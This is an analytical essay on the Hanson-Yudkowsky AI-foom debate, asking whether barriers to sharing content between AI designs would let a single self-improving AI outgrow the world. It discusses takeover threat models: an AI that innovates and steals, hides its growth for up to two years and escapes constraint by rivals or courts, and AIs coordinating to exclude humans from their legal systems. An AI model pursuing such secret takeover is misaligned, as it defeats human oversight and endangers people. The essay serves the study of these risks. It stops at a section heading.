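# Does the Case for a Sudden Local AI Takeoff Depend on Standards Barriers Between AI Systems?

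## The dispute over a single AI overtaking the world

The AI-foom debate is a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about takeoff, the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They use "foom" for a takeoff in which an AI rewrites its own program, gets better at rewriting it as a result, and quickly surpasses everything else. In 2008, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world, including other AIs.

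"Eliezer says standards barriers are why AIs would 'foom' locally," Hanson wrote on 6 December 2008 in a blog post titled "Shared AI Wins". By "locally" he meant that one AI would grow quickly from too small for anyone to notice to powerful enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with the rest of their exchange. A standard is a shared format or design convention that lets separately built systems use each other's parts, as when one maker's bulb fits another maker's lamp. A standards barrier is the difficulty of moving knowledge or improvements between systems that have no such convention. On Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky, then, whether one AI can get far ahead of the others depends on how easily AIs can use what other AIs have worked out.

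### How the debate ran

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's author biography, *Robin Hanson*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, which works on how to build AI whose values suit human beings ("Friendly AI", in his phrase). In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where most of the debate took place, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

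A first exchange in June 2008 broke off when both men had to travel. Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing much of anything. Hanson asked why a small team with an AI should do better.

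Standards came up on 16 November, three weeks before "Shared AI Wins", when Hanson listed factors (fifteen in the printed version) that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. The list included shared standards, leaks of information, dependence on suppliers and legal barriers. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some more. One was that competitors with very different designs will vary more in their results, which might work against shared standards. Another was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, which he thought helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

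Two days later Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. "Hand-coded" means written by programmers rather than copied from a scanned human brain, the kind Hanson expected to come first. Both figures cover the case where the AI is hand-coded, its rise is sudden and unannounced, and only one AI is involved, so neither is an estimate of the last condition alone.

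The most relevant posts appeared in one week of December. On the 1st, Yudkowsky defined the event he expected. On the 3rd, he argued that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. Hanson replied on the 6th that shared standards favour groups over loners. On the 7th, in a post meant to end the discussion, he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". The main exchange was over by the middle of the month.

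Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because, he wrote, contrarians usually win such debates. He returned to the subject in February 2013 and again in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

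### Fast and local

On 1 December, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that the gain happens in one place and leaves one system far more intelligent than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. "Most people who object to this scenario object to the 'fast' part," he said, but Hanson had objected to the "local" part.

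A takeoff can be fast without being local. On 7 December, Hanson described a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly keep to common design standards and share what their systems have learned. He wrote that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly in such a world, but that it is hard to imagine any one project getting vastly ahead. From the record of earlier jumps in growth, he had estimated that an economy after the next jump might double every week to every month, compared with the sixteen years Yudkowsky gave for the existing economy. A takeoff in which many AI systems and firms improve together by trading and copying is a collective takeoff.

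A takeoff can also be local without being fast in Yudkowsky's sense. On 11 December he wrote that his core argument did not depend on the process taking only a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local event, and that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

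The properties are defined separately, but they affect each other. At Jane Street, both men accepted that a local outcome becomes more likely if one project speeds up while the others don't. One reason is that ideas take time to leak. A rival who needs six months to learn of and copy an improvement can keep up with a project that takes ten years, but can do very little about one that takes ten days.

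Hanson's later description of the scenario allows a little more time and is more specific about means. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book on brain emulation, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in software design, which quickly leads them to several more. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of innovating and stealing, and takes over within days to months. Theft matters for the argument about sharing because an AI that steals well may gain from others' work without sharing its own.

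### Architecture and content

Two terms, "architecture" and "content", are central to the dispute. Hanson uses "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its small modular features. Modularity is the degree to which parts can be built, replaced or sold separately. For example, a car's tyres are highly modular, while the layout of its body is much less so.

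Hanson's usual example of content was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand. The statement that Paris is the capital of France is content, and one could add or delete it without changing anything else. The scheme Cyc uses to represent all such statements is part of the architecture. In the comments under "Shared AI Wins", Hanson said that by content he meant anything within an architecture that helps a system focus its attention well, which includes expectations about which patterns are worth looking for as well as facts.

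Yudkowsky drew the line between architecture and content differently. He counted knowing to look for causes and effects in one's surroundings as architecture, though his opponent could count it as content. He used "cognitive content" to mean what a system has already learned, in the form in which the system uses it, as distinct from the raw data it learned from. He held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. The difference matters because a few discoveries by one team could count for a great deal if most of what makes a mind effective is architecture. If most of it is content, there is a huge stock of small things to gather, and many contributors would gather them faster than one.

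### Five things that AI systems might exchange

"Sharing" covers several transactions, some much harder than others. Suppose one firm builds a program that recognises apples on a packing line, and another firm uses a quite different design to build one that recognises apples at a supermarket till.

The firms could exchange raw data, in this case photographs labeled to show which ones contain apples. Any program that accepts pictures can use them. The receiving program must still do all the learning itself, but Yudkowsky observed that this makes more sense as computing gets cheaper. His example of such data was the databases of stored games that chess programs use.

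Learned content is harder to share. The packing-line program has formed an internal concept of an apple and built further knowledge on it, about bruises or ripeness, for example. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time and each form their own concept of it. From then on, he wrote, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He expected trouble even between two programs with identical source code that had learned separately, though they could start building a common language by looking at the same apple and matching the concepts it calls to mind. He thought the barrier would be far higher between programs of different design.

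The packing-line program might also improve its own code, for instance by finding a faster way to store and look up the apples it has seen. It can install the change in itself at once, but the supermarket program can't use the new code because it stores its memories differently. Yudkowsky thought that the obstacles to trading learned content also applied to trading such improvements.

However, the new code is based on an idea that somebody could state in general terms and reimplement for the other design. Yudkowsky allowed that abstract insights would transfer more easily between designs, and that a new general method for a task many minds perform might be well worth selling. The buyer would have to understand the idea well enough to use it, which would be hard for a program that can only deal with fruit.

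Last, the supermarket could send its photographs to the packing firm's program and pay for the answers. This is trade in finished outputs or services, which is how most firms deal with one another. The two programs need only a shared format for the question and the reply. The supermarket's own program gets no better at recognising apples unless it learns from the answers, in which case the output of one system has become raw data for the other.

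Spillover is the part of one project's progress that reaches its rivals, whether by trade, copying or leaks, and some of it can be involuntary. Hanson pointed out in his list of 16 November that competitors who share standards and design features can make better use of whatever leaks. For example, a thief gains little from a stolen file of learned content if the thief's system cannot read it.

### What counts as one system

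The debaters did not always mean the same thing by one AI. Yudkowsky wrote of "a single coherent cognitive system". Hanson's 2016 passage described an AI together with its small team, his UberTool was a company, and the Jane Street motion referred only to first movers.

The choice can change the answer. If the packing firm runs a thousand copies of its program, and every night they pool what they learned that day, no copy is ahead of the other 999, so progress is collective at the level of the single program. But the copies together may be far ahead of every other apple recogniser in the world, which would make the progress local at the level of the group. Yudkowsky allowed for this case when he granted that programs of one family might be designed to trade content among themselves.

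The same reasoning can be extended to companies and countries. A company might own several families of programs that cannot read each other's content, and still gain on its rivals because its engineers carry ideas from one family to the next. A country might hold a dozen such companies, none far ahead of the others because staff and ideas move freely between them, while very little crosses the border. The country may then have outgrown the world even though no single company has. The obstacles to sharing also differ by level. Incompatible formats may do less to keep improvements in than secrecy does between companies, or than the law does between countries.

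The rise of human beings, which both men used as a precedent, has the same ambiguity. Humans outgrew the rest of the living world as a species, not as individual brains, and Hanson attributes their success largely to the insights they passed on to one another. Their rise was a local takeoff relative to chimpanzees but a collective one among humans.

### Why safety arguments care

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's reasoning on 7 December. An AI that grows mainly by its own means needs little from the rest of the world. Once it is powerful enough, no rival, customer or court can constrain it, and only its own values would lead it to treat people as more than raw material. Its behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what it will value when it is strong. Somebody therefore has to choose those values beforehand and design the AI to keep them through every later change it makes to itself.

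Whether one AI could dominate the world is a separate question from whether it would do harm, which depends on its goals. Yudkowsky objected early on when Hanson seemed to equate the two, arguing that a mind more powerful than any other could be entirely benevolent if it had the right final goals. He feared that an AI with goals picked more or less at random would turn the galaxies into something worthless, such as paperclips.

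Hanson expected more familiar safeguards to work if many AIs were roughly equal in strength. AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and attacking humans would endanger those institutions. Developers could also carry insurance against damage their AIs might do. Yudkowsky feared collective takeoffs as well. He thought AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems, so humans would be in danger even without a single AI ruler.

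The two positions also point to opposite policies on sharing. Hanson advised anyone worried about one competitor dominating the rest to promote whatever narrows the gap between them, including shared standards and leaks of information. Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that he would prefer more secrecy in general, because it favours small concentrations of ability, which made him feel "slightly better about the outcome".

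## Yudkowsky's argument that different designs keep improvements local

Yudkowsky made his case against trade between AIs in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008 reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. In it he sorted possible futures into those his theory permits and those it rules out. He permitted, for example, a takeoff that begins with an AI less intelligent than its programmers. He ruled out an AI that improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's forecast, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills widely and improve as a group, though none could do so alone. He warned that he might be misreading Hanson.

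He ruled that forecast out for two main reasons. First, he thought human-like skill in a field such as biology research requires a whole mind, so narrow AIs would not get that good. Second, he thought it would be too hard for AIs of different designs to trade knowledge or improvements.

### The steps of the argument

The argument about trade has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Content that one AI has learned is very hard to move into an AI of a different design.
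2. Moving it is hard even between two copies of one program, if each copy has learned separately.
3. Changes that an AI makes to its own code meet the same obstacles.
4. General insights would travel better, but only between AIs advanced enough to do AI theory, and a takeoff would probably begin before there are many of those.
5. An AI's improvements, and the growth that builds on them, therefore stay with that AI.

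Yudkowsky compared the growth to compound interest. An AI that finds a faster way to search its memory can use the time it saves to look for a second improvement, which may speed up the search for a third. Rivals that can't use the first improvement also don't get its help in finding the later ones.

Yudkowsky wrote that improvements will "definitely stay put" if the world at the time of a takeoff is anything like the one he saw around him, in which the designs of rival projects had nothing in common. He accepted that this might change, but thought it was up to his opponents to show that it would.

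### Why learned content is hard to move

Suppose the first AI in Yudkowsky's apple example stores its concept of an apple as number 4071, and the second stores its own as 902. The first AI has also learned the rule "if a 4071 has a 388, send it to 15", which means that bruised apples go to the juice press. The second AI cannot use this rule until somebody matches the numbers. The AIs can match 4071 to 902 by looking at the same apple, and they can match their numbers for bruises in the same way. A concept such as "will not keep until Friday" is harder to match because there is nothing to point at.

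These two AIs at least store their knowledge in the same form. An AI of another design might have no numbered concepts and no rules, only a large table of past cases, so nothing in it would correspond to 4071. Yudkowsky thought that just creating a language in which two such AIs could exchange facts would take "an immense amount of work". Transferring knowledge in the form an AI uses would be harder still.

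People pass knowledge to one another all the time, but they share a brain design, so their example doesn't show that AIs with different designs could do the same. At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky explained why people must share a design. If a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. Evolution therefore can't build complex machinery from genes that only some people carry, and has to spread each part through the whole species before adding the next. AI programmers don't have this limit. In an earlier post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs could have less in common than a human has with a petunia. But that claim is about which designs are possible, and people who build AIs may still copy one another and end up with similar ones.

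The human case also counts against Yudkowsky in one respect. People can't copy memories from brain to brain any more than his two AIs can, yet they have built up science and industry by talking and writing, so slow, indirect exchange can evidently convey a lot of knowledge. He answered at Jane Street that talk is a poor substitute for belonging to one mind. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, he said, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. He expected an AI that added hardware to a single mind to gain far more than separate minds would gain by talking. If he was right, a single large AI would have an advantage even over AIs that talked to each other freely, so this part of his case doesn't need a barrier between designs.

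### When importing pays

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that someone writing a new AI program would usually find it easier to have it redo all the learning from standard examples. Whether that stays true depends on costs, as the following invented figures illustrate.

A firm wants its AI to have knowledge that an AI of another design already has. The firm can build a translator between the two for a one-time cost of 500 units, then transfer each package of knowledge for 20 units. Or its AI can learn each package from raw data for 100 units.

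| Packages | Import all of them | Relearn at 100 each | Relearn at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 620 | 600 | 60 |
| 7 | 640 | 700 | 70 |
| 20 | 900 | 2,000 | 200 |

Each imported package saves 80 units, so the translator's cost is recovered after 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25 packages, and a firm that wants seven or more should import. If cheaper computing then cuts the cost of relearning to 10 while a transfer still costs 20, importing costs more than relearning however many packages the firm wants, even if the translator is free. Yudkowsky had this effect in mind when he wrote that cheaper computing makes it easier to share the data and do one's own learning.

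The result depends on relearning getting cheaper faster than transfer does. If all three costs fall to a tenth, to 50 for the translator, 2 for a transfer and 10 for relearning, importing is still cheaper overall from the seventh package, as before. Relearning is mostly machine time, so its cost should fall with the price of computing. Human engineers did the translation between unlike designs in 2008, and their time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. This difference would shrink if AIs learned to write translators. Relearning also requires the data, so cheap computing helps little if the knowledge came from two years of trials in a factory that the buyer can't enter.

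The argument about locality has a larger difficulty. If rivals with similar data can relearn for 10 units what the leading AI knows, they have no reason to buy its knowledge, but that knowledge also gives it no lasting lead, because they can gain the same abilities themselves. Easy relearning therefore explains why AIs might not trade content, but not why one of them would stay ahead. To explain that, Yudkowsky needs either data that the others can't get or improvements that nobody can relearn from data, such as changes to an AI's own code.

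### Code changes and the sophistication step

Yudkowsky conceded that the insight behind a code change might be worth selling, but he argued that AIs could trade such insights only at a late stage.

To use an insight from a foreign design, an AI must understand the algorithm, know what it is for and work out how to build a version that suits its own code. Yudkowsky held that an AI capable of all this can do its own AI theory. So for many AIs to trade insights, they would all have to reach that level before any of them took off. He doubted this would happen. He thought sharing gets harder before it gets easier as AIs become more sophisticated, and he was "not sure" that they would get past the harder stage before a takeoff.

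Whether this follows depends on when a takeoff can begin, and his statements on this vary. In "Hard Takeoff", posted the day before, he expected "the real FOOM" when an AI becomes smart enough to do AI theory, which he described as something like being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He added that the AI might reach that level through a cascade of improvements that began at a more primitive one. On 11 December he wrote that an AI becomes able to strongly improve itself "at, or probably considerably before" the point where it could write its own AI textbooks.

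If a takeoff can begin considerably before an AI can do AI theory, the first AI to start one may be far ahead before any other AI can buy its insights. Yudkowsky described how an AI duller than its makers might start a takeoff this early, by carrying out crude operations much faster than they can until each improvement it makes leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. But if a takeoff begins only when an AI can do AI theory, an AI can trade insights as soon as it can take off. Trade would then depend on whether any other AI reached that level at about the same time.

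Yudkowsky also treats understanding an insight as if it took the same ability as coming up with one. Many programmers can implement a published algorithm that they could never have invented, and AIs may go through a similar stage, in which they could trade insights but not produce deep new ones. It is unclear how much this would help a collective takeoff, because an AI that can use others' insights could also apply them to itself, and so might be close to taking off anyway.

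A more serious gap is that programmers can do the understanding for their AIs. A programmer can read about another project's algorithm and write a version for her own. Yudkowsky relied on this himself at Jane Street, where he imagined a small team combining a few new insights of its own with ones published by scientists elsewhere. Insights can therefore pass between quite different designs long before any AI can do theory, which makes it more likely that several projects will approach the threshold together. This route stops working well once an AI improves faster than people can read about its improvements, so Yudkowsky's point is much stronger for the period after a takeoff has begun than for the years leading up to it.

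Finally, some trade requires no understanding of how the product works. A person who buys a light bulb only has to know that it fits the socket. If AIs had parts with matching connections, one AI could use another's improved part without understanding it. Yudkowsky's argument applies to AIs that have no such connections, and he and Hanson disagreed about whether AIs would have them.

### Evidence from the AI field of 2008

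Yudkowsky drew his evidence from the AI of the time. Programmers could not buy a standard database of learned content and plug it into a new system, whether a chess player or a program that looks for patterns in data. Only a few algorithms were in general use. He had also attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle the full range of tasks people can. The designs presented there were so diverse that he found it "very hard to imagine directly trading cognitive content between any two of them".

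On the same day, Hanson published a post called "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that new theories are too easy to make up, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied on 4 December that his claim about sharing met this standard, because anyone could look at AI research and see that there "isn't a lot of cognitive content shared".

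In the same reply, however, he was wary of this kind of evidence, because past events usually fit more than one explanation and those explanations can lead to different predictions. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That growth might depend on the passage of time, on how much firms invest, or on how much thinking researchers do. These explanations give different predictions if computers start doing the research.

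His own evidence has the same weakness. Programs in 2008 didn't trade content, perhaps because their designs were incompatible, as he believed. If so, trade should remain rare for as long as designs differ. But the programs may instead have learned too little to be worth buying from, in which case trade should grow as AIs come to know more. Or compatibility may have been possible but researchers had no reason to work on it, in which case trade should grow once paying customers want it.

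Hanson favoured the third. He answered on 6 December that "visionaries" naturally take incompatible approaches, while makers of commercial software try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than about making real systems. If he was right, an AGI conference is a poor sample of the software industry, since it attracts people who want to try out their own designs. But Yudkowsky had also said that the vast majority of AI applications started from data and did their own learning. That claim covers ordinary programs as well as visionary ones, so Hanson's objection doesn't account for all of Yudkowsky's evidence.

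Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this again at Jane Street in 2011. According to the transcript (Hanson and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky said that AI projects "look a lot like species", which share genes only among their own members. He granted that projects sometimes imported published libraries of code. But he thought a project that used only published work and its own code would be at a much smaller disadvantage than a country that cut itself off from world trade.

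Hanson compared these projects to the first cars, which inventors could build without worrying about whether they suited the roads or the filling stations. Once there was a car industry, with suppliers and repair shops, the parts had to fit together. He expected strong economic pressure towards standards in any large economy of smart machines. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the first AI of the relevant kind to be a prototype from a research project. The AGI conference is a fair sample if he was right, but a misleading one if the AI comes from a mature industry, and his survey of the field can't show which it will be.

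### Exceptions

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Programmers might deliberately build a group of AIs to trade content within one family of code. In the long run, the need to translate between designs would also be less likely to stop superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people, from sharing content.

Together, these exceptions limit the barrier to AIs from different families, during the period when they can improve themselves but can't yet translate for one another. If most firms built their AIs on a few shared designs, most AIs could exchange improvements with many others, and the barrier would divide a few big groups instead of isolating every project. Yudkowsky called such a group a "code-clade", after the biologist's word for a branch of the family tree. He had in mind AIs designed to exchange improvements, and nothing in his argument limits a clade to a single owner.

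Yudkowsky's own scenario contains a third case of content crossing between designs. At Jane Street he described an AI that takes a lot of information off the internet and absorbs it very rapidly. People wrote that material for other people, whose brains differ from the AI's design at least as much as another AI would. If the AI can learn from human writing, it could presumably also learn from what another AI wrote. The barrier would still block the direct transfer of internal concepts, but AIs that read well could get around it. An AI might gain this ability only late in its development, as Yudkowsky's remark about the hump suggests, but by his account it has the ability by the time it is taking over the world.

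### Why a barrier does not create a leader

Even if all these objections fail and every AI project's improvements stay within that project, this would explain why a lead lasts but not how a project gets one. The barrier would also keep the eventual winner from using other projects' improvements. At Jane Street, Hanson imagined a team with thirty insights that others lack, while the others have thirty that the team lacks. If no insights pass between them, the team keeps its own thirty but doesn't get the others' thirty.

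An example separates the effect of the barrier from the effect of speed. Suppose two projects can exchange nothing and improve at the same rate, but one starts thirty days earlier. If their abilities double every 300 days, the first is always about 7% more capable than the second. If they double every ten days, it is always eight times as capable. The barrier is the same in both cases, and it only stops the second project from catching up by copying. For the first project's relative lead to grow, doubling times must shorten as ability rises. Yudkowsky expected this for other reasons, since he thought that an AI working on its own design would progress ever faster.

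He had a separate reason for expecting one project to pull ahead. He told the Jane Street audience that one project would cross a threshold of intelligence first, much as the ancestors of humans did when they left other apes behind. Its makers would then have a working mind they could keep improving. Everyone else would still rely on human brains, which nobody can modify and which "cannot really make very good use of the insights".

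Hanson agreed that a sharp threshold could favour whoever crossed it first. His example was a computer copy of a human brain, which is useless until it is nearly perfect and then works as well as the person. If computing were already cheap when a team first got such a copy to run, the team could quickly make a great many more. He thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive by then. He was more sceptical that a change in brain architecture had set humans apart from chimpanzees, and gave more weight to humans having learned to work together.

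## Hanson's argument that shared standards favour the group

Hanson agreed that AI projects in 2008 had little in common, but he took this as a sign that the field was young. In "Shared AI Wins", his reply of 6 December, he wrote that almost every new technology comes in many styles at first, and that most makers later settle on one, which then looks like the obvious choice. His examples of forgotten alternatives include steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail. He added that technologies people have only imagined, such as human-level AI, vary most of all.

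### How one style wins

Once working versions exist, people slowly learn which designs work better. A popular design also has an advantage because more people make parts for it and know how to repair it, so a newcomer may do best to adopt it even if another design is slightly better. Competitors then concentrate on small variations around the accepted design, and those who stick with an odd standard tend to become marginal.

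Hanson applied this to AI, arguing that developers who share enough standards can use one another's improvements, so the group slowly builds up a large stock of content. A loner has to produce all of that content from scratch, and rarely beats such a group.

But markets take time to settle on a standard. The pattern is therefore a poor guide if the first AI capable of a takeoff is a research prototype, as Yudkowsky expected, and appears before they have done so.

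### What a common format saves

Suppose ten AI designs should all be able to exchange content with one another. Without a standard, each pair needs its own two-way translator, for a total of 45. With a common format, each design needs one adapter to convert its content to the format and back, for a total of ten. In general, *n* designs need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators or *n* adapters. An eleventh design would need ten more translators but only one more adapter.

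The saving also changes which trades are worth making. In the earlier invented example, a translator cost 500 units and each imported package of knowledge saved 80, so importing from a partner was worthwhile only if the firm wanted at least seven of that partner's packages. If an adapter also costs 500, the firm needs to want at least seven packages in total across all nine partners. It can therefore import one or two packages from each of several partners, too few to justify a separate translator for any of them.

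A standard doesn't help if relearning a package takes less effort than transferring it, and a common format can convey only what it has terms for. The first firm to build an adapter also has nobody to trade with, so a standard needs a big customer, a dominant supplier or an agreement to get it started.

### How far a loner or a secretive firm can get

A simple model shows why sharing could matter so much. In it, ten firms start with equal stocks of content. Each can add 1% a month to the stock it works from, and no two firms find the same thing. Nine of them pool what they find, so their common stock grows by 9% a month and reaches about eight times its original size after two years. The tenth works alone, and its stock grows to only about 1.3 times its original size. To keep up, it would have to be nine times as productive as each of the others. The advantage of pooling shrinks if the nine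 often duplicate one another's work.

A shrewder tenth firm would adopt the standard, take everything the others share and keep its own discoveries secret. It would get ahead of the group, but never by more than 12.5%. If *x* is the ratio of its stock to the group's, then each month *x* becomes (1.01*x* + 0.09)/1.09, which settles at 1.125. The lead is limited because most of what the firm uses comes from the group, which has it too. The lead would grow without limit only if the firm could add 9% a month by itself, as much as the other nine combined.

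Yudkowsky made much the same point in words. He wrote on 26 November that a company with trade secrets adds a small private advantage to the progress it gets from the outside world, which is different from having more progress inside than outside. He and Hanson largely agreed that a local takeoff would require one AI to improve itself about as fast as everyone else combined could improve their AIs, but only Yudkowsky thought this likely.

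Hanson's list of 16 November, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky as "Friendliness Factors", includes other things that affect the size of a lead. When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains, though this would matter less to a project that could do without suppliers. Leaks and shared standards help laggards copy the leader. Legal barriers can have the opposite effect by stopping competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs. The law could therefore keep improvements inside one firm even if every firm used the same design.

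Yudkowsky added a factor, variance in structure, which is how much competitors' designs differ. Hanson's point about convergence is in effect that this variance shrinks as a technology matures.

Hanson tested his list against major historical changes. The form of life we know seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly because of shared standards. But these are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. Yudkowsky also thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison, and preferred the case of human brains.

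### Why there would be so much to share

Shared standards matter little if AI systems have little worth sharing. Hanson's underlying claim was that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, and that architecture matters less. He called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He wrote that nobody could build a working cell, ecosystem or economy that way either, because each needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure.

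In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby was an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to expect, that parents direct the babies' attention to useful things, and that people "just tell them lots of stuff too". Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. It would still need some basic rules of reasoning, such as how to change a belief in response to evidence. Hanson was happy to include these rules, but thought that to get very far an AI would also have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

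### Engelbart's missing details

Hanson's main historical example was Engelbart, whose team did not lack general ideas. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern computer tools would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

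Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he thought this was because better tools helped with too little of the work of inventing. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but had overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing happens in the brain, which a word processor doesn't improve. Yudkowsky compared such tools to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A compiler applied to its own code may make itself 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't make it better at finding further improvements.

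He imagined a firm whose tools give it a 50% boost, which leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Together these multiply its productivity by 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01, or about 1.67. That is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. He wrote that the outcome could be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the inventing.

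Engelbart's failure fits both explanations. Hanson would expect a team with an AI that can do research to lack the thousands of small insights too, whereas Yudkowsky would expect the AI to produce them. No team in the 1960s had such an AI, so we can't tell from Engelbart's case which of them is right.

### Cyc and the lesson of Eurisko

Hanson's example of an AI project that took content seriously was Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of commonsense knowledge. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb and could revise them. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. People would therefore have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and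 learn for itself.

Cyc was also an attempt at a standard. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quoted, R. V. Guha and Lenat described it as a "shared information resource" for many programs, and its code as scaffolding for the content. Yudkowsky had said that AI programmers didn't use off-the-shelf databases of this kind. Hanson expected that if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

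Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before. If Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France became "G17 is the G18 of G19", Cyc could still combine it with other statements about G17, but nothing in Cyc would connect G17 with streets, trains or a river. Yudkowsky thought human readers had been supplying that connection whenever they saw the word "Paris". He considered Cyc's knowledge fake, apart perhaps from some simple mathematics.

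Hanson called this a terrible test, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol. That is true, but the person could still find the way to the railway station, and Cyc couldn't. Hanson granted that conversation is a limited ability, but thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to develop first.

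This objection is more serious for Hanson than the cost of translators. A common format can transfer symbols from one AI to another without transferring whatever gave them meaning. If Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, even a perfect adapter would have given other AIs a long list of statements but hardly any understanding.

Later events favour Yudkowsky on Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the two men's predictions, notes that today's most advanced AIs do not need Cyc's knowledge. It adds that by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little information or the wrong format. But in "Shared AI Wins" Hanson had written that Cyc's content "may or may not" start a community of AIs that share, and that the contents of emulated brains might do so instead, so his argument did not depend wholly on Cyc. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against coding knowledge by hand,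 but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI designs converge.

### Cities and minds

In February 2010, Hanson compared the search for a theory of minds to a search for a theory of cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people there had organised themselves, although nobody understood at a deep level why the city worked so well. He imagined some very clever people who discover a mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a vastly better city, sell its land for trillions and use the money to conquer the world. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because what makes cities work is mostly "getting lots of details right". New technology allows better designs, but the gains come gradually. He expected minds to improve gradually too, because, like cities, they have many parts that depend on one another in complicated ways.

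The comparison of minds to cities supports Hanson's case against sudden redesign more than his case for sharing. If the parts of a mind depend closely on one another, it is hard to redesign the whole at once, but it is also hard to use a part from one mind in another, just as New York can't import a district from Tokyo. The sharing Hanson described requires many modular features, and the more a mind resembles a city, the fewer it will have.

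AI developers, unlike planners redesigning a city's streets, can try a new design on a copy of the system and discard it if it fails. Trials on copies would make large changes less risky, but developers would still have to work out which changes to try.

Yudkowsky had made a related point in December 2008, after Hanson said that some systems are just "a mass of details". Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from how soon people will find them and how large a group that would take. Hanson's doubts were mostly about finding them, and AI's record of such insights did not look encouraging to him.

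### Twenty insights

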